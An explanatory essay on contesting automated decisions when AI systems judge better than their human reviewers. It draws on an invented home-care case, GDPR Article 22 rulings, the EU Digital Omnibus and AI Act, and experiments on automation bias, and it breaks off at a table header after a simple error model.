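# Contesting decisions made by AI systems more capable than their reviewers

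## What does it take to contest a decision?

Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision as wrong and get it changed. The term is used mostly for automated decisions. Banks, employers, online platforms and public authorities use software to grant or refuse credit, jobs, accounts and care, and the law often gives the people affected some way to object. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, provides for a right to obtain human intervention, express one's point of view and contest the decision. Such rights rest on the assumption that the human reviewer can tell whether the software got the case wrong. That assumption becomes less likely to hold as AI systems decide more cases, faster, and by reasoning that the reviewer cannot follow.

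In an invented case, Maureen Tully, who is 81 and lives alone, applies to her regional care authority for a home-care allowance, which would pay for an aide on weekday mornings. An assessor visits for forty minutes and fills in a form. An AI system processes the form together with Tully's medical records and estimates her need at 41 points out of 100. The allowance starts at 50, so the authority sends her a letter of refusal with a telephone number to call for a human review. The assessor had mistakenly ticked "washes and dresses without help" because Tully was already dressed when he came and told him that she managed. She manages because her daughter comes over every morning, and the daughter is moving away in the spring.

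### From the letter to the remedy

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) divides an idealised challenge into six stages. A person discovers a harmful decision, asks for an explanation, considers whether a challenge is worth making, and argues their case. The system may then reply with a justification, and somebody resolves the dispute. Tully's challenge can fail at any of these stages.

A challenge can fail before Tully has done anything. *Challenging the Machine*, published in Lawfare by the organisers of a 2024 workshop in the United States, calls notice a prerequisite of contestability, where notice means a letter that the recipient can understand and act on. One workshop participant with severe physical disabilities described how hard it was to challenge the Idaho agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, after it adopted an automated process for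 assessing need. Acting on even a clear letter is hard for someone in Tully's position. Australia's Inspector-General of Aged Care argued in *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) that rights have little practical value without accessible ways to assert them, and that relying on complaints puts an undue burden on people who lack the confidence, support or capacity to make one. If Tully doesn't appeal, her case will never appear in the appeal statistics.

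Suppose Tully rings the number and asks for reasons. Diakopoulos separates an explanation, which gives the facts and process behind a result, from a justification, which gives the norm that makes the result acceptable. The explanation is that Tully scored 41, largely because she washes and dresses alone. The justification is that money is short and the authority reserves the allowance for people who cannot manage basic personal care. She can contest the explanation by showing that the facts are wrong, or the justification by arguing that the policy is wrong.

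Next she has to find a ground of contest, the particular thing she says is wrong. It might be the data, the rule that sets the threshold at 50, the authority's power to decide in this way, the procedure (a visit that was too short, say) or the judgment itself, if every input was right but the estimate was still too low. The data are by far the easiest for her to contest, since she knows better than anyone who helps her dress. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, list three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision: wrong information about the person, decisive facts that the system never had, and conflicting predictions from equally well-supported models. Tully has the first two kinds, in the ticked box and her daughter's move, but she has no way to get conflicting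 predictions.

A person affected by a decision will probably have to find any error in it herself. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that developers and authorities have to show that a model is reliable overall, while the affected person has to detect the error in a single decision. The operator, meaning the company or authority that uses the system and answers for its decisions, may prefer that she not find it.

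How much the daughter must prove depends on what she is asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn the decision. A short statement from her ought to be enough for a review, while overturning the refusal might take a report from an occupational therapist. An operator that demands the therapist's report before it will open the file effectively prevents most people with a good case and little money from appealing.

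The sequence tends to break down when the operator replies. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traced 43 real challenges to AI systems and found long, repetitive struggles in which operators denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the channels for complaint, withheld information or delayed. The cases were chosen because they were well-documented and high-impact, and many were public campaigns or lawsuits. They illustrate these tactics well but are a poor guide to how often operators use them in ordinary appeals such as Tully's, which is more likely to get a standard letter.

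If she persists, a reviewer looks at the decision again. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the aim as "a credible second look", an impartial reconsideration on a set timetable by someone whose jurisdiction does not depend on the operator's goodwill and whose access to the record the operator cannot take away. Diakopoulos treats this look and its consequences as a single stage, resolution, but they are worth separating because a reviewer can agree with Tully and little may follow. A full remedy would start the allowance, pay for the months she missed and correct the form so that next year's assessment does not repeat the mistake. It might also add a question about who helps the applicant now. Pi and colleagues found that outcomes ranged from restitution for one person, to changes to the system, to nothing much. They advise challengers to treat carrying out a promised change as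 a separate stage.

### Recourse, explanation and oversight

Recourse is one of three ideas easily confused with contestability, and it causes the most trouble because it has two meanings. Lawyers use the word for any remedy against a decision. In machine learning, it means accepting the existing decision as correct and changing one's own situation to get a better result next time. Huang and Grote's example is a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Such advice concerns future decisions and assumes that the applicant and operator are cooperating, whereas a contest is an adversarial challenge to a past decision. In Tully's case, machine-learning recourse would be grotesque, because the change that would win her the allowance is becoming unable to dress herself.

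An explanation alone also doesn't let a person contest a decision. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) distinguish understanding from action and remark that explanations without contestability remain passive information. Tully could fully understand her refusal and still have nobody to send her objection to. She could also win without an explanation of how the model works, if the authority showed her the form. How much technical explanation methods help a person find an error is a separate question.

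Routine human oversight differs from an appeal in who starts it and what they know. If the authority had an official check every refusal before it went out, that official would see the same form with the same ticked box and have no reason to doubt it. Tully's appeal brings in a fact from outside the file. Huang and Grote note that this kind of oversight can even make a decision harder to contest, because a person challenging a human decision made with a machine's recommendation has to work out both whether the recommendation was right and how the human used it.

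*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation and design, uses the term more widely. It counts operators and third parties among those who can contest a decision, and distinguishes courts from other channels and individual from collective action. Collective action matters in practice because a group can pay for expertise that Tully can't afford. But the right to human review belongs to the individual, and its effectiveness depends on the reviewer.

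### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. These are meant to be jointly necessary and sufficient, so an overseer who lacks any one of them is not effective. So in practice, someone hearing an appeal needs authority to change the result, access to the record, time, competence and a willingness to disagree.

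Authority is the most obvious requirement, and Australia offers a real parallel to Tully's case. Its Integrated Assessment Tool sorts older people into funding levels for care at home. The tool uses a rules-based algorithm, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, so the example doesn't depend on an AI more capable than its assessors. An October 2025 notice, released under freedom of information law by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), allows assessors to override the tool, replacing its result with another, to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care. They may not use an override to move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another. Lauren Liao, writing for an Australian aged-care guide, reports that earlier guidance had promised assessors an override function.

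The department does not let assessors change the algorithm's result because it wants consistent and equitable results, and it points out that the algorithm draws on more than 22,000 assessments. Assessors who could each adjust the level might well treat similar people differently. But a trained assessor who visits someone at home and sees that the result is wrong cannot change it. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, as EconoTimes reported in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials substitute a decision when the result is clinically inappropriate. The government has promised a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027. The investigation supports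 the conclusion that a remedy was missing, but it did not establish how often the tool gives a wrong result.

Failures of the other conditions are harder to notice. If Tully's reviewer has full authority but only the score and the refusal letter, the reviewer will not see the ticked box. With the whole file but only six minutes, the reviewer will see the box but have no time to call the daughter. The reviewer also needs competence, which here means knowing, for instance, that proud people understate their needs to strangers. And a reviewer whose manager treats each override as a mistake to account for will find reasons to uphold the refusal. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that interface designers cannot prevent ill intentions, though motivating and satisfying work might make good ones more likely. That seems right, but a better interface will do little to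 offset pressure from a manager's targets.

How fully each condition must be met depends on the ground of contest. A reviewer can correct a wrongly ticked box with a phone call and common sense. To say that the estimate of 41 was too low even though the data were correct, the reviewer must be able to judge need at least about as well as the system does.

### The capability gap

The capability gap is the amount by which a system judges a class of cases better than its reviewers do unaided. If the system is right about 95 in 100 home-care applications and the authority's reviewers, working alone, are right about 85, the gap is ten percentage points. The gap can vary between classes of cases, so the same system might be well ahead of reviewers on routine applications and behind them on people with rare conditions. It is also an average, so a reviewer who does worse than the system over a thousand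 files may still be right about Tully after speaking to her daughter. Whether such reviewers improve decisions overall is a harder, empirical question.

People who doubt that human review can last often confuse this gap with three separate strains on review. One is volume. The Australian auditors counted about 113,150 people waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025. If one in twenty of them later appealed and each appeal took two hours, the appeals would need about seven full-time reviewers. Spending two hours on every case would need about 140. That would cost far more, but more money solves the problem.

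Speed is a separate problem, because money cannot make up for lost time. If the authority's system rechecked existing allowances every night and stopped payments the next morning, Tully's aide would not come on Tuesday, however good the reviewer who read her file in March. The usual remedy is to delay the effect of a decision until someone has looked at it. Moreira and colleagues cite trading bots and autonomous weapons as systems that act too fast for anyone to challenge them in real time.

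The last strain is reasoning that the reviewer cannot follow. If the estimate of 41 came from a pattern across hundreds of details in Tully's medical records, extra staff and a longer deadline would not help the reviewer judge whether the pattern supports the estimate. This problem often accompanies a capability gap, but either can occur without the other, since a short checklist that is easy to follow may predict better than an expert, and a model that no one can follow may predict worse. Secrecy can have the same effect even when the system is simple. The Ombudsman called the Australian tool a "technological black box" because the public could not see how answers became results.

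### Decisions with and without a later test

Asking who judges better assumes that there is a right answer, and sometimes there is one that becomes known later. Freiesleben and colleagues formalise the loan case. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The lender wants to approve exactly those applicants with y = 1 but cannot see y, so it estimates the probability p(x) of repayment from the applicant's recorded features x and approves when p(x) is above a chosen threshold τ. The decision can be wrong because the recorded features are false, as with Tully's ticked box, or because the model's estimate of p is off. It can also be wrong when both are accurate, since a person with a 90 per cent chance of repaying sometimes defaults. The lender sets the threshold according to how many mistakes of this last kind it will accept.

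Lenders can later check an approval by seeing whether the borrower repays, but they can't check a refusal this way. Wrongly refused applicants, who have the most reason to appeal, therefore have no repayment record on the loan to support their case.

Whether an offender commits another crime may test a prediction that the judge relied on, but no later event can show that a four-year sentence was fair and six years would not have been. Similarly, if Tully falls while dressing alone in May, that counts against the estimate of her need, but no event will settle whether her need should come before a neighbour's when the budget covers only one of them.

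The capability gap between a system and its reviewers can be measured only where later outcomes show whether decisions were right. An operator with years of outcomes can show a reviewer how often people who disagreed with the system turned out to be wrong, and a sensible reviewer will give that weight. Without outcomes, a claim that the system judges better can only mean that it agrees more often with a panel of experts or with the operator's own rules, and an affected person is entitled to dispute the experts' judgment and the rules too.

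## When does the law count human involvement as meaningful?

If Tully's care authority were in the European Union, her rights under data protection law would depend on how much a human contributed to the refusal. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing a home-care allowance easily counts as significant. The word "solely" is harder to apply, because almost every operator can point to a human involved in the process. Tully's authority could point to the assessor who filled in the form and to whoever signed the letter.

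### A prohibition with exceptions

Paragraph 1 of the article gives people a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, and scholars disagreed for years about whether this lets operators decide automatically until somebody objects or prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union adopted the second, stricter reading in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. Under the first reading, the duty to object would fall hardest on the people least able to meet it. Tully, for example, would have to realise that software had produced her 41 points before she could object, and a standard letter might not mention it.

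Under the exceptions in paragraph 2, an operator may decide by automated means alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An operator that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must itself set out suitable safeguards. A public body like Tully's care authority would normally rely on a statute, so the quality of her review would depend on what the national legislature had written. For health data and other sensitive categories, paragraph 4 also requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The system used Tully's medical records, so her authority would have to meet that condition too.

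Article 22 does not apply if a human really participated in the decision. Where it does apply, human intervention after the decision is a safeguard for the person affected. Nearly all the rulings concern participation before the decision, but they are a fair guide to appeals as well, since a reviewer who does no more than the staff whose participation was ruled inadequate is hardly a safeguard. Awkwardly, if an official really had weighed Tully's file before refusing her, she would lose the protection of Article 22 and have only whatever appeal ordinary administrative law gave her.

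The usual starting point for telling meaningful involvement from a formality is the guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party issued in 2017. The Working Party brought together the national data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Board, which does so today, has endorsed the guidelines. Under them, a token gesture is not enough. Whoever oversees the decision must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines leave many questions unanswered, including how an operator proves that its oversight meets these conditions.

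### Exam scores, bank staff and credit scores

In 2021 the Portuguese data protection authority, the CNPD, examined a university's plan to use proctoring software in exams. The software would analyse students' biometric patterns through their webcams and score the likelihood of fraud, and professors would use the score to decide whether to investigate. The university argued that Article 22 did not apply because professors kept the final say. The CNPD disagreed. Mike explains that the university had given professors no guidance on interpreting the scores and no criteria for their decisions, which the authority thought could lead them to routinely confirm the software's results.

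The CNPD was judging a plan, so it had no record of professors deferring to the software. It inferred from the missing guidance that they would. This seems reasonable, because a professor who sees a high fraud score without knowing what produces a high score has little else to go on.

Caixabank, a Spanish bank, built profiles of its customers, which its employees used when deciding on credit and prices. In January 2021 the Spanish authority, the AEPD, found that Article 22 did not apply because the employees exercised independent judgment in individual cases. The bank still had to pay €6 million because it had not properly informed customers about the profiles and had relied on invalid consent. In 2022 the AEPD reached the same conclusion about Article 22 for the dating app Grindr, whose employees looked at automated signals before removing content or blocking accounts. Mike argues that such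 findings need closer scrutiny where a platform moderates millions of items a day, since employees may have no real opportunity to depart from the signal.

Other rulings deal with humans who act too early to count. The Italian authority investigated the food delivery company Foodinho, which argued that its system was not solely automated because employees had set the parameters by hand. The authority rejected this argument in June 2021. People who configure a system take no part in the decisions it later produces about individual riders. The officials who set Tully's threshold at 50 would not count either. Her assessor's case is less clear, since he met her and dealt with her case specifically. But he only supplied the input and had no part in scoring the form at 41 points or refusing her because of that score, so he probably would not count.

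The software also does not have to be sophisticated. In 2019 the Finnish authority applied Article 22 to Svea Ekonomi, a lender that automatically excluded credit applicants based on an age limit. A rules-based tool like the one Australia uses for aged care could therefore fall under the article if an EU country adopted it. It probably would, because assessors are not allowed to override the funding level and so are not the ones deciding it.

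In the SCHUFA case, a lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA, Germany's major credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

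The Court was also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The bureau would then owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. In its 2025 Dun and Bradstreet judgment, the Court considered the separate question of how much an operator has to explain.

Mike reads SCHUFA as confirming that nominal human review does not take a decision outside Article 22. This follows fairly naturally from the holding but goes a step further, because the Court did not examine how any bank employee had reviewed a file. It looked at how heavily lenders relied on the score, and their reasons for relying on it made no difference. A lender with a very accurate score has good reason to draw strongly on it, and so do its conscientious employees. As scores improve, more decisions will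 probably come under Article 22 even if nobody behaves any worse.

Legal scholars have tried to turn these rulings into a general standard. Mike cites Biber, who holds that a reviewer who lacks authority, a framework for interpreting the output, or a practical opportunity to reach another conclusion is in effect absent. Sarra, also cited by Mike, holds that the operator must prove that a human intervened specifically and materially in the individual decision, and that general monitoring of the system is not enough. This burden of proof decided the best-known case on human checks.

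### Uber in court and before the regulator

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber could not substantiate what these employees had done and that the drivers had not had a genuine opportunity to be heard. It regarded the human involvement as not much more than symbolic. It applied Article 22 of the GDPR and, under the regulation's separate right of access, ordered Uber to disclose information about the criteria behind the closures.

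Uber lost largely because it could not prove its account, not because the court found that staff in Kraków never opened a file. Operators therefore need a record, made at the time, of what each reviewer saw and why the reviewer agreed. Mike quotes Metikoš and Ausloos, who see a demanding test emerging from such cases, under which the reviewer must be technically capable of understanding the output, have the power to hear the person concerned, and be in a position to reach a different conclusion.

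The second Uber case, which involved other drivers, led to a regulator's fine. It began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted complaints by 171 French drivers to the French data protection authority. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority handled the case under the GDPR's system of a single lead regulator. In August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), the case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and it permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were closed.

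The Dutch authority found that Uber had breached the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Uber has ended the practices and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final judgment. The EDPB summary does not describe any human check, whereas the argument in the 2023 case was entirely about the quality of one. The fine therefore adds little to the law on what a reviewer must do, though it shows that breaches can be very expensive.

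The appeal may depend on whether a temporary suspension affects a driver seriously enough for Article 22 to apply, a question that has little to do with reviewers. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court declined to apply the article to temporary suspensions after a fraud signal, because they were reversible. It took the same view of the automatic allocation of rides, because the economic effects were short-term. But it did apply the article to fines that Ola, a competitor of Uber, deducted automatically for poor performance. The Dutch authority has now treated temporary suspensions as unlawful too, and the drivers' lost income was central to its decision. Mike suggests distinguishing a missed opportunity, such as a ride that goes to somebody else, from a judgment about the person that changes their standing on the platform. A suspension for suspected fraud looks much more like a judgment about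 the driver, even if it lasts two days. The courts have not yet said whether they agree.

### The law in December 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The article would have stated when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would have stayed, but a conditional permission is a weaker basis for the prohibition that the Court found in SCHUFA. The member states removed the change in the first compromise text of the Council of the EU. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the removal. The Council's explanatory note from April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the compromise kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions.

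The drafts loosen the contract exception. Under the 2017 guidelines, an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if the operator has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. A lender whose staff could decide on loans therefore has trouble claiming necessity. The May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) removes most of that difficulty in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation. The fact that a human could make the decision would no longer prevent the operator from automating it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the operator should use the least intrusive one.

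This change would let more operators lawfully remove human involvement before the decision, and they would then owe human intervention only to people who ask for it. Protection would depend more on people like Tully appealing.

By June the wording on Article 22 seemed settled. A Presidency note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), listed both the amendment and the recital as unchanged from the previous draft. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), that position contains a new article on processing personal data for AI. The June draft dealt with this only in a recital, so the member states had reopened at least one other GDPR question since then. The June wording is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence of what they agreed on Article 22.

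None of it is law yet. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that position in February 2027. The present Article 22 applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

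Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on essential public benefits, so Tully's system would probably qualify. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it), and disregard or reverse the output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

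These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the part of the Omnibus on the AI Act has postponed them. Cornelißen notes that the new dates have been in force since July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 of the AI Act can undermine Article 22 of the GDPR. Mike discusses Sarra's objection that the competent human oversight the AI Act requires takes a decision outside Article 22. An operator that complies with the AI Act may therefore no longer have to let people contest its decisions, leaving them with the AI Act's narrower right to an explanation. Sarra proposes that only a specific and traceable intervention that determines the outcome should displace Article 22. This would help, but people would still have fewer rights when a thorough human check before the decision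 missed the error.

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Council proposes to. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Since February 2026, the new rules have generally allowed solely automated decisions, provided the operator informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules remain mainly for sensitive data, including health data, so they would still cover a British Tully. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". It does not define "meaningful", though it requires operators to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers may settle the question by regulation for particular kinds of case, and could use this power to demand more of reviewers or to accept a fairly light check.

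On 6 October 2026, Colorado's Department of Law issued an interim draft of the rules implementing the state's Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. The draft covers disclosure, correction of data and reconsideration. Kerry Thornhill filed a comment on it, which the research site Contestability published as *Making review rights usable*. The comment gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information". If the actual reason was that the record showed four months of experience and the minimum was twelve, the applicant needs both numbers to know whether to question the record or the criterion.

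Thornhill also asks for reviewers with authority to change the decision, protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending, and records, made during the review, of what the reviewer considered. Such records would have supplied the evidence missing in the Amsterdam case. These are suggestions to the department, which has not adopted them.

In Europe, the EDPB has also chosen recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same subject in parallel. Rules about reviewers are hard to apply to recruitment because software may filter out applicants before any human sees their files. If software rejects four hundred applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the remaining twenty applications, the recruiter has taken no part in those four hundred rejections.

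### What an operator does not have to show

In these rulings, regulators and courts have generally considered whether the human had authority to depart from the output, criteria for doing so, and a practical chance to do it. They have given little attention to whether the human could tell that the output was wrong.

There are traces of such a requirement. The 2017 guidelines mention competence as well as authority, Metikoš and Ausloos want reviewers who understand the output, and the AI Act requires that overseers be able to notice anomalies. But a reviewer can understand an output without being able to find fault with it. Someone who knows what Tully's 41 points mean, how the scale works and where the threshold lies may still have no way to judge whether 41 is the right score for her. The authorities have done little to press this point, as the Caixabank decision shows. The AEPD found that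 the employees judged independently, and that was enough regardless of how good their judgment was.

The legal conditions for meaningful human involvement are nearly sufficient when Tully disputes the ticked box, which anybody can check. They fall short when she accepts the data but disputes the estimate, because authority and written criteria cannot make a reviewer as good as the system at judging need.

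Criteria can even hide the problem. Suppose the Portuguese university had told its professors to investigate every score above 80 and to watch the recording when the score was between 60 and 80. That would have answered the CNPD's objection on paper. If the recording shows another person in the room, the guidance works well. But if the score rests on eye-movement patterns that no professor can interpret, the guidance gives professors no way to discover that a student is innocent.

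A record of overrides, the usual evidence of independence, has the same weakness. Suppose the care authority refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly. One reviewer, who cannot tell which refusals are wrong, overturns 40 more or less at random. On average, this corrects two errors and creates 38 new ones, raising the total from 50 to 86. Another reviewer reads all 1,000 files closely, finds nothing to fault and upholds every refusal, so the total stays at 50. An inspector who counts departures from the output would see real human involvement in the first reviewer's record and suspect the second of rubber-stamping. How often actual reviewers resemble either of them would have to be measured.

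The authorities have understandable reasons for not testing whether reviewers notice errors. A court can read a job description, instructions and a decision log, but it cannot easily establish what a clerk would have noticed. Article 22 also has purposes other than accuracy, since people have an interest in being heard by someone who answers for the result, even when that person predicts no better than the software. An operator could still measure what its reviewers notice, for instance by giving them files with known errors and counting how many they find. No authority asked for such a figure in any of these cases, from the Portuguese exams to the Uber drivers, so an operator whose reviewers would have found no errors could have met the same conditions.

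## Does human review help when the system errs less than the reviewer?

Most reviewers neither overturn refusals at random nor uphold every one. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still reduce its errors if enough of the decisions they overturn were wrong. Experiments on people checking AI output show that this sometimes happens, and simple arithmetic helps predict when.

### People checking AI output

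Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They express each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average results, measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, a medium-sized gain. Only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35.

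An authority that already runs a good system should worry about the shortfall. On decision tasks the AI alone generally beat people alone, so the shortfall there is probably mostly relative to the AI. Results varied a lot around the average, though, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with the researchers checking only 30 papers at each stage. The people in these experiments were also doing a task with AI help, which differs from hearing an appeal by someone with something to add.

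An experiment on default judgments more closely resembles legal review. Courts issue these judgments when a defendant, often someone sued over an old debt, never responds. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained 66 law students to check debt files against seven legal requirements. Randomly chosen students saw recommendations from an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.1, each supported by quotations from the file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and about a quarter faster.

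They also did one to three points better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although these differences were not statistically significant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The quotations presumably helped, since checking a quoted date is quicker than finding it in 55 pages, but no group saw the recommendations without quotations, so the experiment can't show how much.

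In a randomised trial with general cardiologists, reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5 per cent of the model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (made-up statements). The cardiologists overseeing the model spotted most of them. Typically the model had assumed the patient's sex or mentioned a feature that was not in the heart scan report. A careful reader can find such errors by checking the record.

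Errors of judgment are harder to catch. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, most of them with advice from GPT-4. When the model gave a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, the radiologists gave the same wrong answer 25 to 31 per cent of the time. When it gave a ranked list of five diagnoses with a wrong one at the top, they agreed with the top one 63 to 80 per cent of the time. The groups did not see the same mistakes, and some radiologists would have made the same mistake without the advice. Still, a gap this large suggests that an operator can make its reviewers more or less deferential by changing how it presents a result.

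*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found even stronger deference. Its 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. A system that outperforms its reviewers would probably be wrong much less often, so these radiologists had more reason than most reviewers to be wary.

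Automation bias alone cannot make decisions worse than the system's own. Reviewers who accept every decision leave the system's errors uncorrected but add none, because reviewers add errors only when they override correct decisions.

### The older evidence

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had already found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations across 106 experiments, mostly with AI that was not generative. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46, but when the AI alone did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

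In one set of experiments, people and an AI working together were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. In telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

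People can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

The best-known number from the knee-scan experiment is misleading. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians read 200 MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. Some started with the AI and others without it. Accuracy was 87.2 per cent without AI and 96.4 per cent with it. The clinicians made 290 mistakes in the 8,000 readings with AI. In 132 of these,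 or 45.5 per cent, the clinician had been right alone but answered wrongly after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. Wang and colleagues attributed these mistakes to automation bias. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

Some of the 132 mistakes may be due to ordinary inconsistency. In 1.7 per cent of all readings, clinicians switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one when the AI was wrong, but in 0.8 per cent they switched from wrong to right even though the AI was wrong. The 45.5 per cent is also a large share of a small total, compared with the roughly 1,020 mistakes the same clinicians had made without AI.

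The AI was wrong in about 9 per cent of the readings, or roughly 730. So clinicians who were less accurate than the AI on average still removed more than half of its errors. This is the opposite of the average result in the meta-analyses, and it means a capability gap does not by itself make review useless.

Wang and colleagues also estimated that withholding the software's diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead would reduce mistakes from 290 to about 265. This modest gain may not carry over to stronger systems. In the simulation study *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, withholding advice helped when the human was the better judge, but showing all of it was preferable when the system was better.

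### When overriding reduces errors

Suppose a decision has only two outcomes, such as grant and refuse, so that reversing a wrong decision always makes it right. Let e be the error share, the fraction of decisions reaching the reviewer that are wrong, and let r be the reviewer's error rate. Assume that the reviewer errs at rate r whether the system was right or wrong, so the reviewer's errors are independent of the system's, and that the reviewer overrides the system whenever they disagree.

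Suppose a system decides a fraction e of cases wrongly, and a reviewer who overrides it whenever they disagree errs at a rate r, whether or not the system was right. The reviewer misses a fraction r of the system's errors, which leaves r × e of all cases wrong, and wrongly overturns a fraction r of its correct decisions, which adds r × (1 − e). The total is r, so review reduces errors only if r is less than e. The system's accuracy doesn't affect the final error rate, because the reviewer's judgment decides every case.

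Suppose Tully's care authority sends out 1,000 refusals, and its system is wrong 3 per cent of the time while its reviewers are wrong 15 per cent of the time. Because the share of wrong refusals is far below the reviewers' own error rate, having them review all 1,000 raises the number of errors from 30 to 150.

Appeals change the result because people wrongly refused are more likely to appeal than people rightly refused. Suppose 60 per cent of the wrongly refused appeal, and 5 per cent of the rightly refused. That makes 18 justified appeals and about 48 unjustified ones, so 27 per cent of appeals are justified. The same reviewers then cut the errors from 30 to 22. But if the system becomes right 99.5 per cent of the time, only three of about 53 appeals are justified, and review raises the errors from 5 to about 10.

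| What reviewers see | Error share | Errors before | Corrected | Added | Errors after |
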